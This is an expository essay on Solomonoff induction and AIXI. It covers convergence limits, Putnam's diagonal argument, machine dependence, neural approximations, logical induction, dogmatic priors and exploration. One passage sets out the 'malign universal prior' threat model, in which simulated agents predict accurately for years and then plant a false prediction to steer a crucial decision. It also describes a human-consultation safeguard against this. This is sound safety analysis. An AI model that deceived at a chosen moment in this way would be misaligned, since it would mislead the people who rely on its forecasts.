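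Hutter and Muchnik proved that some universal predictors fail to converge on some random sequence, and left open whether all do. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf convergence of Solomonoff's mixture*, showed that every universal mixture fails in this way. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends the Hutter–Muchnik argument from the fair coin to any computable distribution that meets a boundedness condition, and calls the result "an additional blow" to the theory's standing as a gold standard for learning.

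The exceptional sequences matter little for prediction because together they have probability zero, but they do show that universality has a drawback. Hutter and Muchnik also built a predictor that converges on every random sequence, whatever the computable distribution. They did this by leaving out most of the semimeasures that are not proper distributions, so their predictor does not dominate everything Solomonoff's does.

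### Accuracy at a chosen moment

A more practical limitation is that the bounds restrict the total error but not its timing. In the toy case, nearly all the loss came at the eleventh bit. If the source were "a million 1s, then 0s", most of the loss would come after a million almost perfect predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter report that when the source is a definite computable sequence, the probability of a wrong bit at step t is below 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of steps. The exceptions may still include a step where an error matters.

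In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that someone might exploit this gap deliberately. The programs in the universal prior include simulations of entire universes. Some of these universes have simple laws, and hence short programs, but enough room and time for intelligent life to evolve. Their inhabitants could work out that someone somewhere might be using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could also work out which parts of their own universe a short program would read as its output, and arrange what appears there.

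Suppose they reproduce another world's camera frames perfectly for years and then, just before a crucial decision, predict a false frame that steers the decision in their favor. Their program keeps its weight as long as its frames are right. When the camera records a different frame, the program loses its weight and the predictor recovers, but the decision may already have been made. In the toy case, too, "always 1" lost its weight only after the predictor had relied on it to predict the eleventh bit.

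The argument depends on whether such a program could be shorter than the honest one, and so outweigh it. The program has to specify only the laws and starting conditions of its universe and the place where it reads the output. The civilisation, including its model of the world with the camera, follows from those laws and needs no extra bits. The honest program must specify the laws of the camera's world and also pick out this one camera. Christiano suggests that the inhabitants might need fewer bits to pick it out, because they would concentrate on the few streams of observations that feed into important decisions. Nobody can calculate either program's length, and both lengths depend on the universal machine, so the argument shows that such a program could outweigh the honest one but not how likely this is.

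The regret bound still applies. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long, false frames can cause at most 1,000 bits of regret relative to it, however many civilisations take part. This rules out endless deception, but 1,000 bits is enough for hundreds of serious errors, and the deceivers can choose when each one happens.

One response is to change how the predictions are used. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, describes a machine that learns to imitate a person and asks that person what to do when its leading hypotheses disagree. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it, and asks with the remaining probability. In the toy case, "always 1" and "ten 1s, then 0s" give opposite predictions for the eleventh bit, so the machine would be certain to ask if both were among the leading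 hypotheses. Waiting for the crucial moment therefore doesn't help a deceptive program, because the machine asks the person when that program disagrees with the honest one.

This works only if the honest program has enough weight to count as a leading hypothesis. After ten 1s, the true hypothesis in the toy case has a weight of about 0.06, so a cut-off of 0.1 would exclude it and the machine would go ahead without asking. A lower cut-off is safer but leads to more questions. The method also needs someone who can answer those questions, which is possible when the machine is predicting what a person would do next, but not when it is predicting what tomorrow's camera frame will show.

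No real machine could run these simulations, but that may not remove the problem. The universal prior ignores how long a program takes, whereas a predictor with a limited number of steps per bit would never get as far as the first living cell in a simulated universe. David Matolcsi's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) instead considers an honest and very capable machine that people consult before a major decision. If the machine concludes that most machines in its situation are inside simulations run by someone who wants to sway that decision, its honest forecast is whatever the simulators would show it next. It can reach this conclusion by reasoning about the simulators' universe without running it. On Matolcsi's view, the problem can arise for any predictor that takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation, even if it doesn't use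 the universal prior.

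## The assumptions: a computable world, a chosen machine and unlimited computation

Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies only to sources whose probabilities some program can compute. The predictor has to run infinitely many programs on a universal machine that somebody has to choose. Critics have attacked all three assumptions, and defending one can undermine the defence of another.

### A world that some program can describe

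Realizability is the assumption that the true source of the observations is among the predictor's hypotheses. Legg's coin learner had no hypothesis that matched the bent coin, so it kept predicting one half forever. For Solomonoff induction, realizability means that some program computes the source's probabilities. The program need not compute the observations themselves, so a fair coin is realizable even though almost certainly no program computes its flips.

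Nobody knows whether the physical world meets this condition. Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate the claim that nature is computable. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who said that, as far as he knew, nature was not subject to the computational limits of statisticians.

The best reply is to compare the universal predictor with other predictors instead of with the truth. The regret bound holds even in an uncomputable world, so if some program predicts such a world well, the universal predictor does too. Sterkenburg likens this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach argued that nobody can show that induction will succeed, but that it may succeed whenever any method does.

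The predictor can do well even on sequences that no program predicts well. One example comes from numbering all programs and setting bit i of a sequence to 1 if program i eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can compute this sequence. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's (2021) *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* calls such sequences a blind spot, because the predictor gives each of them a probability of zero.

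But the first million bits have a short description. Anyone who knows how many of the first million programs stop can run them all in parallel until that many have stopped, and then knows that the rest never will. It takes about 50 bits to write down this count and the number of programs, so the predictor's total log loss over the million bits is at most about 50 bits plus the fixed length of the procedure. Assigning probability one half to every bit would give a loss of a million bits. The predictor's loss still grows without limit as the sequence continues.

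The reply guarantees nothing if every computable rival predicts badly. It also concerns only total loss, so the predictor may still miss a pattern that is easy to see. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give an example in which every second bit repeats the bit before it. For some sequence of this kind, the probability the predictor assigns to the repeated bits does not converge to 1. The regret bound allows this because gains on the other bits can make up for the losses. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, note that the version of the prior rescaled to sum to one behaves better on sequences with uncomputable parts.

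### Putnam's diagonal argument

Comparing the predictor with all computable predictors would be a stronger defence if the predictor were computable too, but in 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that this is impossible. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument, Putnam required that such a method eventually detect every computable pattern and that a program be able to carry it out, then showed that no method can meet both requirements.

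Take any computable predictor and build a sequence that always contradicts it:

1. Compute the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
2. If this probability is above one half, make the next bit 0. Otherwise make it 1.
3. Add the bit to the sequence and repeat.

The predictor is computable, so these steps form a program and the sequence is computable too. The predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so it loses at least 1 bit at every step. The program that produces the sequence has no loss, so the predictor's regret relative to it grows forever, and the predictor never detects the pattern.

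Laplace's rule of succession is a simple computable predictor. After n bits, k of which are 1s, it gives a 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). The construction defeats it as follows:

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 bits |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 bits |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 1.32 bits |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 bits |
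| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 1.22 bits |

The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule alternates between 1 and 0. A predictor with more hypotheses would recognise this pattern, but the same three steps would produce a different sequence that defeats that predictor.

Leike and Hutter use the construction to show that the universal prior M is uncomputable. If M were computable, the contrary sequence would be too, so by dominance M would give every opening stretch of it a probability of at least some fixed w > 0. But the construction ensures that M gives its first t bits a probability of at most 2^(−t), which eventually falls below w.

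### Why semimeasures only seem to escape

Semimeasures seem to offer a way around Putnam's argument, and Sterkenburg explains why with functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list every computable function that gives an answer for every input. Then a new function could take the number i, compute the i-th function's answer for i, and add 1. The new function would be computable but differ from every function on the list, so no such list exists. If the list may also include functions whose programs never finish on some inputs, the contradiction disappears. The new function is then on the list at some position i, and it gives no answer for i.

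Semimeasures correspond to these unfinished computations. A program can list all the lower-semicomputable semimeasures. M, taken as an assignment of probabilities to whole strings, belongs to this class and dominates every semimeasure in it.

A prediction, however, is a ratio of two such probabilities, M(x1)/M(x). A computer can approach each of them from below, but as both estimates rise, the ratio can go up or down. Suppose after a week of searching for programs, the estimate for 1111 is 0.10 and the estimate for 11111 is 0.09, so the predicted probability of another 1 is 0.9. The next day the search finds programs with a total weight of 0.05 that print 11110. The estimate for 1111 rises to 0.15 and the prediction falls to 0.6, though later finds might raise it again.

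A quantity is limit-computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converge on it. The guesses can move in either direction, and nobody can tell how close the current one is. Leike and Hutter proved that M's predictions are limit-computable but not lower-semicomputable. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof of the second part. Suppose that a program could approach each prediction from below. Then someone could construct a sequence like this:

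1. Write 1s, and keep computing the lower bounds on the probability of another 1 after each possible number of them, until one of these bounds exceeds one half. This must happen, because M learns the sequence of all 1s.
2. Stop at that number of 1s and write a 0.
3. Continue with 1s until the same thing happens again, then write another 0, and so on.

The resulting sequence is computable, but at infinitely many places where the next bit is 0, M assigns a probability above one half to a 1. This contradicts the theorem that M converges on every computable sequence. The construction needs bounds that never fall, because a limit-computable estimate could rise above one half and then fall below it again.

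Two adjustments to the prior M don't make its predictions computable. Rescaling M so that its probabilities sum to one leaves the predictions only limit-computable. Leike and Hutter show that removing the programs that eventually stop producing output gives a result that, on some universal machines, isn't even limit-computable.

They consider limit-computability the minimum for a useful ideal, since one can stop the calculation at any time and use the current guess. Sterkenburg replies that somebody must decide when to stop. If a program makes that decision, the procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make it, the method is not usable. Treating every limit-computable predictor as a possible method does not help either, because Putnam's construction also applies to that class and shows that no limit-computable predictor is universal for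 it.

Yudkowsky defends the theory differently, arguing that someone who can state a program that would solve a problem with unlimited computing power is less confused about what the problem is. He compares this to chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, and Claude Shannon later described how one could, by searching through the possible moves. In the comments, gjm objects that Shannon's search is finite and that a reduced version could already run on the hardware of his time, whereas Solomonoff's sum is infinite. Another reader points out that trying every possible order is a complete solution to sorting a list but doesn't resemble the methods people use. Yudkowsky's argument supports the theory as a definition of good prediction, but not as a design for a predictor.

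### The choice of machine

The weights also depend on the universal machine. The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which states that for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x,

where K_U(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x on U. The proof is short. Any program for V also works on U with V's code word in front, and the same holds the other way round, so c is the length of the longer code word. A predictor based on U therefore loses at most c bits more, over all time, than one based on V.

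The theorem is weak because c can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the camera in the room sends 10,000 bits a second, or 864 million bits a day. For any day-long recording, real or invented, someone can design a universal machine that prints the whole recording if the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the program as an ordinary machine would. On this machine the recording has a one-bit program, so the prior gives it a probability of at least one half before the camera is switched on. On the ordinary machine, the shortest program might have to contain almost the entire recording.

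Sterkenburg explains that c becomes negligible compared with the length of the data if the two machines are fixed first and the data then grow, but that for fixed data, one can choose machines that make the two complexities differ by any amount. People making predictions are usually in the second situation, because their data are finite and no theorem determines which machine they should use. A machine that required a billion-bit code word before every ordinary program would still be universal, but a predictor based on it could make poor predictions for more than a day of camera frames before its predictions improved.

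Defenders can answer that the disagreement is temporary, because Solomonoff's convergence theorem implies that the predictions based on any two machines converge to each other if the source is computable.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the theory have a standard reply to each of two objections. They answer objections to the choice of machine by saying that the predictions eventually converge, and they answer the objection that nobody can compute the predictions by pointing to computable approximations. Sterkenburg describes a 2023 argument by the philosopher Sven Neth that no one can use both replies at once. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation fails on some computable sequence. Different approximations can fail on different sequences, so nothing guarantees that their predictions will ever agree.

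For example, suppose one research group's approximation includes coins with every possible bias but no alternating sequences, and so predicts by Laplace's rule. Another group's approximation adds the hypothesis that 1s and 0s alternate. When the data alternate, the first group's probability of a 1 stays close to one half, while the second group's soon switches between almost 1 and almost 0, and more data will never make their predictions agree.

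The two groups could agree in advance on which patterns to leave out, and their predictions might then converge. But they would have ruled out some computable sequences before seeing any data, which Solomonoff's prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

A defender might also say that the approximations are only a way of working out one's real, uncomputable probabilities. The defender would then have to explain how a physical machine could have uncomputable probabilities when everything it does comes from a computation that stops. Without that explanation, the dilemma remains. The convergence result applies to a predictor that nobody can build, and any real predictor still depends on somebody's choice of machine and method of approximation.

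### Neural networks as approximations

Some researchers nevertheless treat the universal prior as an ideal and train neural networks to approach it. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training sets by trial and error. If training reduces log loss on sequences drawn from some distribution, the best possible network reproduces that distribution's predictions. Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore trained networks on the output of random programs.

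They wrote the programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each one for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and up to 256 output symbols. Each network trained on 64 million sequences. They tested five kinds of network, each in three sizes. These included transformers, the design behind most large language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a memory.

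Nobody can calculate the ideal predictor's loss, so the researchers compared the networks' losses with an upper bound on the ideal loss, derived from shortened versions of the programs that had produced the data. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, which the researchers describe as rather loose, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. The transformers also became slightly more accurate on a separate set of 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In another experiment, the researchers trained the networks on sequences from random sources in which each symbol's probability depends on a varying number of earlier symbols. An optimal predictor is known for these sources. The largest transformer matched it on sequences of 256 symbols but did badly on sequences of 1,024, where LSTMs did better.

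The researchers say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal. Putnam's argument implies that they cannot be, because a trained network is a computable predictor.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied neural networks before any training. The networks computed functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. There are 2^128 such functions, more than 10^38. They set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function resulted each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. They counted a function as more complex the less its table of outputs could be shortened by Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method. According to Sterkenburg's summary, the probability of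 a function falls roughly as 2 to the power of minus this complexity, which resembles the weights in the universal prior.

The bias depends on how the random parameters are drawn. For some networks, drawing them from a much wider range weakened the preference for simple functions so much that most of the probability went to complex functions, because there are far more of them.

Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important but doubts that Solomonoff's theory helps to explain it. For any computable prediction method, someone can choose a universal machine that, within a given limit on program length and running time, imitates only that method. The method then counts as an approximation to the universal predictor based on that machine. Laplace's rule would qualify, as would a rule that always gives 0 a probability of 0.99. If every computable method is an approximation to the ideal,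 then calling a neural network one doesn't explain why it predicts well. Sterkenburg thinks researchers should study the network's particular preference directly to explain why it suits the data people care about.

His objection loses some force once someone fixes the machine and measures how far a predictor falls short of the mixture based on it. Li and Teng do this in the preprint *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), whose proofs they checked after AI tools drafted them. Their measure, η, is the predictor's average extra log loss on sequences drawn from the mixture. If the test sources are also drawn according to the prior, the extra squared error is at most about 0.69 × η on average. But for a single source with weight w, it can be as large as roughly η/w.

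The proof that the errors can be this large uses an opening stretch of data to which the mixture assigns a very low probability, say one in a million. Take a predictor that copies the mixture everywhere except after this opening, where it gives each bit a probability of one half for the next 10,000 steps. This adds at most 1 bit of loss per step, but only one time in a million, so η is at most 0.01 bits. If the true source produces that opening and then continues in a way the mixture would have predicted, the predictor does no better than chance for 10,000 steps, and an average score would hardly show it. As a remedy, Li and Teng suggest training more on rare but important kinds of source, since the guarantee for a family of sources depends on its share of the training data.

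Their results also show that the choice of machine can greatly weaken the guarantee for average error. If training uses one machine's prior and testing uses another's, and the machines differ by c bits, the guarantee's term for the approximation is multiplied by up to 4^c, or about a trillion when c is 20. An exact predictor would lose at most 20 extra bits in that case.

Putnam's argument also limits these results. Li and Teng prove that any predictor with a finite η over an infinite sequence has a finite total error on every computable source. No computable predictor can achieve that, so for real networks η is finite only up to a fixed sequence length and grows without bound as that length increases.

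### Learning what follows from what one already knows

Assuming unlimited computation also leaves out the ignorance that comes from not having worked out what follows from what one knows. The universal predictor has, in effect, already run every program. If the observations are the digits of π, then once its weight is concentrated on programs that print π, it predicts the trillionth digit as easily as the tenth. A person who knows how to calculate π doesn't know the trillionth digit until they calculate it. Philosophers call freedom from this ignorance logical omniscience. Standard probability theory requires it too, because anyone whose degrees of belief obey its rules must give every logical truth a probability of 1.

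Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their theory describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. A separate program works through the proofs in a formal system and outputs more theorems each day. The reasoner's probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in the statement "the trillionth digit of π is 7" pays 1 dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 0.1.

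Traders in this market are programs that decide quickly what to buy and sell each day. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The possible gains and losses are those under any assignment of true and false that the theorems published so far do not rule out. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits it.

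Suppose a fast program can list a series of theorems, one a day, long before anyone proves them, and the market keeps pricing them at 60 cents. A trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect a dollar, and buy the next. It would make 40 cents each time and never risk more than 60. The criterion rules this out, so the prices of the theorems on the days they are listed must converge to 1 dollar, even if the proofs come much later.

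Garrabrant and his colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it combines more of the possible traders into one, giving each a budget, much as Solomonoff's mixture gives each program a weight. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit, however the statements turn out. Such prices exist because the amount a trader buys must change smoothly with the price. If the combined trader is buying, the price rises until the trader stops or the price reaches 1 dollar, where buying can't make a profit.

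The prices provably converge to consistent probabilities, which are 1 for every theorem and strictly between 0 and 1 for statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute. For digits of π too far out to calculate in time, the price of "this digit is 7" converges to 10 cents if no fast trader can find a pattern in them. When the statements concern an arbitrary sequence of bits, the limiting probabilities dominate Solomonoff's prior.

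This does not contradict Putnam, because each day's prices are computable but their limits are not. "Logical Induction" considers a statement similar to his construction, "on day n, the price of this statement is below 50 cents." If the price is clearly below 50 cents, the statement is true and the price is too low. If it is clearly above, the statement is false and the price is too high. The market's prices for such statements converge to 50 cents, and a trader whose purchases change smoothly with the price cannot profit from the small differences that remain.

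Logical induction extends the idea that knowledge is predictive success from observations to proofs. In its market, more mathematical knowledge means pricing theorems correctly before anyone has proved them. But it has no equivalent of the regret bound, which limits the universal predictor's total loss in advance. Its theorems establish what the prices converge to but give no useful limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

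## How AIXI uses predictions to choose actions

Unlike the predictors considered so far, AIXI can influence what it observes next through its actions. This changes how useful the guarantees for Solomonoff induction are.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes the setting as a series of cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action, such as moving a limb, and the environment responds with an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. Nonzero rewards can be rare. A chess player might get 1 for winning a game, −1 for losing it and 0 after every other move. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of m cycles.

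In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and the environment as two machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, and the environment writes its responses on the other. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read, so the agent's own computation is not part of the world it predicts. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) remove this separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* by making the agent predict its own actions too.

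If the agent knew the environment, it would only have to plan. It could go through every possible course of events and pick the policy with the highest expected reward. Hutter considers this case unremarkable. AIXI plans the same way but uses the universal prior in place of the known environment.

### The AIXI equation

In cycle k, AIXI takes the action

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

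where a, o and r are the actions, observations and rewards, and "arg max" picks the action that gives the largest value. The last sum runs over every program q that outputs o_1r_1…o_mr_m when the universal machine runs it with the actions a_1…a_m as input, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The equation is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. Take everything that has happened so far and add one imagined continuation up to cycle m. Sum the weights of all the programs that would give exactly these responses to exactly these actions. Programs that contradict the past appear in none of these sums, which is how AIXI learns.
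2. Multiply the result by the total reward in the continuation.
3. Add up these products for all the possible responses in cycle m. This gives a value for each possible last action, and the agent keeps the highest.
4. Repeat the third step for cycle m − 1, then m − 2, and so on back to the present. Take the action with the highest value.

After the environment responds, the agent repeats the whole calculation with the longer history. Turning the values into true expected rewards would require dividing them by the total weight of the programs that fit the past. Hutter omits this step because the divisor is the same for every action.

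The maxima and sums alternate because later actions can depend on earlier responses. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.5 per step by staying beside its charger. The next room gives either 1 on every step, with probability 0.4, or nothing on any step, with probability 0.6, and the robot can return at any time. With ten steps left, staying throughout earns 5, and moving permanently earns 4 on average. But the robot can try the next room for one step and return if it earns nothing there. That plan earns 10 with probability 0.4 and 4.5 with probability 0.6, an average of 6.7. The equation selects this plan, so AIXI explores when it expects exploring to increase its total reward.

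Nobody can carry out the calculation, because the innermost sum is uncomputable and there are too many possible futures to consider. Even with two actions and two responses, 20 cycles have more than a trillion possible continuations. Hutter defined a computable version, AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of programs, but the time it needs doubles with every extra bit of program length allowed. A more practical approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, combines a prediction method from data compression with a search that samples possible futures. Hutter reports that it learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

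### In what sense AIXI is optimal

It follows directly from AIXI's equation that no policy has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. Hutter defined one policy as at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under this prior is at least as high after every possible history, so AIXI ranks highest by definition. He believed that this ranking was a reliable measure of intelligence but had no proof.

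Legg recast this ranking as a single number, now known as the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence. For a policy π it is

Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) × V_ν(π),

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν, K(ν) is the complexity of ν, and V_ν(π) is the reward that π can expect in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Later rewards usually count for less, which keeps the total finite without a fixed lifetime. The formula expresses the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, with the simple ones counting most.

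The weighted sum is the policy's expected reward under the universal prior, which AIXI maximizes, so AIXI has the highest possible score. Calling AIXI the most intelligent agent therefore means accepting these weights. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, still treats this kind of universal agent as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

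Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this property doesn't set AIXI apart. If a rival policy gets more reward than a given policy in some environment, the two must choose differently at some point. There is a computable environment that leads up to this point and then gives a reward of 1 forever after the given policy's choice and 0 forever after the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well in all of them.

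AIXI has no equivalent of the regret bound, and an example in Hutter shows why no agent could have one. Suppose that one of 2^20 codes, about a million, gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent enters it, and all the others give nothing. Specifying the right code takes only about 20 bits, but an agent that doesn't know it may need about a million attempts, because each failure rules out only one code. Until it finds the code, the agent earns no reward, even though its predictions are excellent. If all the codes are equally likely, its total log loss is 1 bit over the first half a million failures and 20 bits over the whole search.

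### An agent that never finds out

Solomonoff's convergence theorem carries over to AIXI, with the actions as extra input. In any computable environment, AIXI's predictions converge to the right probabilities along the history it produces. Leike and Hutter add that AIXI's estimate of its future reward converges too. The theorem doesn't cover the consequences of actions the agent never takes.

Hutter writes that the short programs that fit AIXI's history are its knowledge, because they guide its behaviour. They guide it only through the probabilities they assign to each response after each action. AIXI's knowledge is therefore a set of conditional predictions about what it would observe and what reward it would receive if it acted in a certain way. Experience can correct one of these predictions only if AIXI acts in the way the prediction assumes.

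Suppose that the robot beside the charger may not be able to come back. It considers two environments:

| Environment | Weight | Staying | Moving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 0.4 | 0.5 a step | 1 a step |
| Trap | 0.6 | 0.5 a step | 0 for ever |
| Weighted average | | 0.5 a step | 0.4 a step |

The robot stays. Both environments gave probability 1 to the reward of 0.5, so Bayes' rule leaves the weights at 0.4 and 0.6, and the robot faces the same choice at the next step. It therefore stays forever, predicting every observation with zero log loss but never learning what moving does. If the environment is safe, the robot earns 500 over 1,000 steps when it could have earned 1,000.

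This robot's log loss has no room to improve, but the robot never learns whether moving is safe. If asked, it would answer "40 per cent" on the first day and every day after. Log loss doesn't measure this ignorance because it counts only the observations the robot receives. Anyone who defines knowledge as the ability to predict observations therefore has to say whether that includes observations the agent could have had but never will.

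*Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) gives the usual reason for building an agent around a predictor, which is that more accurate predictions make an agent better at satisfying its goals, all else being equal. Here, the robot predicts the observations it receives with perfect accuracy but gets only half the reward it could have had.

The prior also matters far more in choosing actions than in prediction. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, points out that a passive Bayesian learner can overcome any bias in its prior with enough data. Swapping the two weights in the table would change the limit on a predictor's regret by less than 0.6 bits. The same swap would make the robot move at once, because moving would be worth 0.6 a step instead of 0.4.

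The robot reasons correctly from its beliefs. Under them, moving is a bad gamble, and in the trap environment staying is the right decision. Hutter suggested that one could regard AIXI as optimal in this sense, because it maximises expected reward under a prior, as statisticians do. That defence is convincing if the prior expresses what somebody has reason to believe, but the weights here may reflect only the choice of universal machine.

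Researchers also judge policies by asymptotic optimality, which does not depend on the agent's beliefs. A policy is asymptotically optimal if the gap between its expected future reward and that of the best policy for the true environment, starting from the same history, shrinks to zero. In the safe environment, the robot's gap stays at 0.5 per step. According to Leike and Hutter, Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI fails to meet this standard in some computable environments. Such a failure can last, as it does for the robot, because an agent that has stopped exploring gets no evidence that it should start again.

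### Dogmatic priors

The robot has only two hypotheses, whereas AIXI considers every computable environment, and one might hope that some of the others would get it moving. Leike and Hutter proved that they need not. Take any universal mixture ξ and any computable policy, such as "always stay". Define an environment ν that responds just as ξ predicts while the agent stays, but pays nothing for ever after its first move. Then form a new mixture,

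ξ′ = ½ × ν + (ε/2) × ξ,

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Like ξ, the new mixture gives every computable environment some weight, so it is also universal. An AIXI that uses it reasons as follows:

1. While the agent stays, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so their relative weights never change. ν keeps a share of 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent.
2. If the agent moves, ν pays nothing. ξ has a share of just under 1 per cent and can pay at most 1 a step, so moving is worth less than 0.01 a step.
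3. The agent therefore stays for as long as it expects staying to pay more than 0.01 a step.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because the fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to sets of environments that do not contain their own mixture. For each environment, the extended proof adds a copy that punishes disobedience and has a much larger weight than the original.

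If a predictor used ξ′ instead of ξ, its extra log loss over all time would be at most about 7.6 bits, because ξ keeps a weight of 0.005 in the new mixture. But the same change can make AIXI lose nearly all its reward forever, so the invariance theorem has no counterpart for AIXI.

The failure can occur even if the agent's task is to predict. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for every bit it guesses correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right. It follows this policy and averages 1/3 per step, while random guessing would average 1/2. It can learn to predict which of its guesses will be wrong, but it doesn't change them because it expects any deviation from the policy to end its rewards permanently. An agent that maximizes only the next reward avoids this failure, because when it predicts that the policy's guess will be wrong, deviating can't reduce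 that reward.

For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which every policy is optimal. If the agent lives for 1,000 steps and has two possible actions at each step, every program on their machine starts with 1,000 random bits, one for each step. A 1 swaps the two actions before the environment receives them, and a 0 leaves them unchanged. Whatever the agent does, the environment is equally likely to receive either action, so no choice is better than another.

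These results mean that the Legg–Hutter measure also depends on the machine. For some machines, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

Such priors may come only from contrived machines. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has defined a natural one. Markus Müller tried to in 2010 by letting universal machines simulate each other at random, with shorter translations more likely, and asking which machines would turn up most often in the long run. The process has no stable long-run distribution, so it doesn't single out any machines as natural. Bennett thinks the more basic problem is the separation between the agent's mind and the reality in which it pursues its goals.

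### Making the agent explore

Leike and Hutter mention an exception to this problem, a class of environments in which the agent can always get from any situation to any other. If a Bayesian agent considers only such environments, and looks further and further ahead as time passes, its reward converges to the best possible.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that draws one environment at random, according to its current weights, instead of averaging over its hypotheses. The agent follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. The robot would draw the safe environment with probability 0.4 each time, and would move when it did. The chance that it is still beside the charger after ten draws is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent.

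The agent acts on each environment it draws for an effective horizon, a period long enough to include nearly all of the weight it gives to future rewards. If each reward counts 1 per cent less than the one before, 99 per cent of that weight lies within 459 steps. Keeping the same environment for this long matters when, for example, a robot gets a reward only after moving 50 times in a row. If the robot drew a new environment at every step and had a 0.4 chance of moving each time, its chance of making 50 moves in a row from a given starting point would be less than 1 in 10^19.

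There are several kinds of asymptotic optimality:

| Kind | What shrinks to zero |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | The gap itself, with probability 1 |
| Weak | The average of the gap over all steps so far, with probability 1 |
| In mean | The expected gap at each step |

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for every environment in the class, whatever positive weights the prior assigns. It may keep making large mistakes forever, as long as they become rarer, and Leike and colleagues don't give a rate for this decline. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which adds periods of exploration to a Bayesian agent, achieves weak asymptotic optimality. Peter Sunehag and Hutter proposed optimism, in which the agent acts as if a favourable environment among those still plausible were the true one, so an optimistic robot would move at once.

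These guarantees treat traps strangely. Suppose the robot moves and the environment is the trap. It gets no reward from then on, but no other policy could get any from that point either, so its gap is zero and it counts as optimal. By this standard the robot should move even if it is 99.9 per cent sure of a trap. Leike and Hutter raise this objection themselves, and add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to lose it a great deal of reward.

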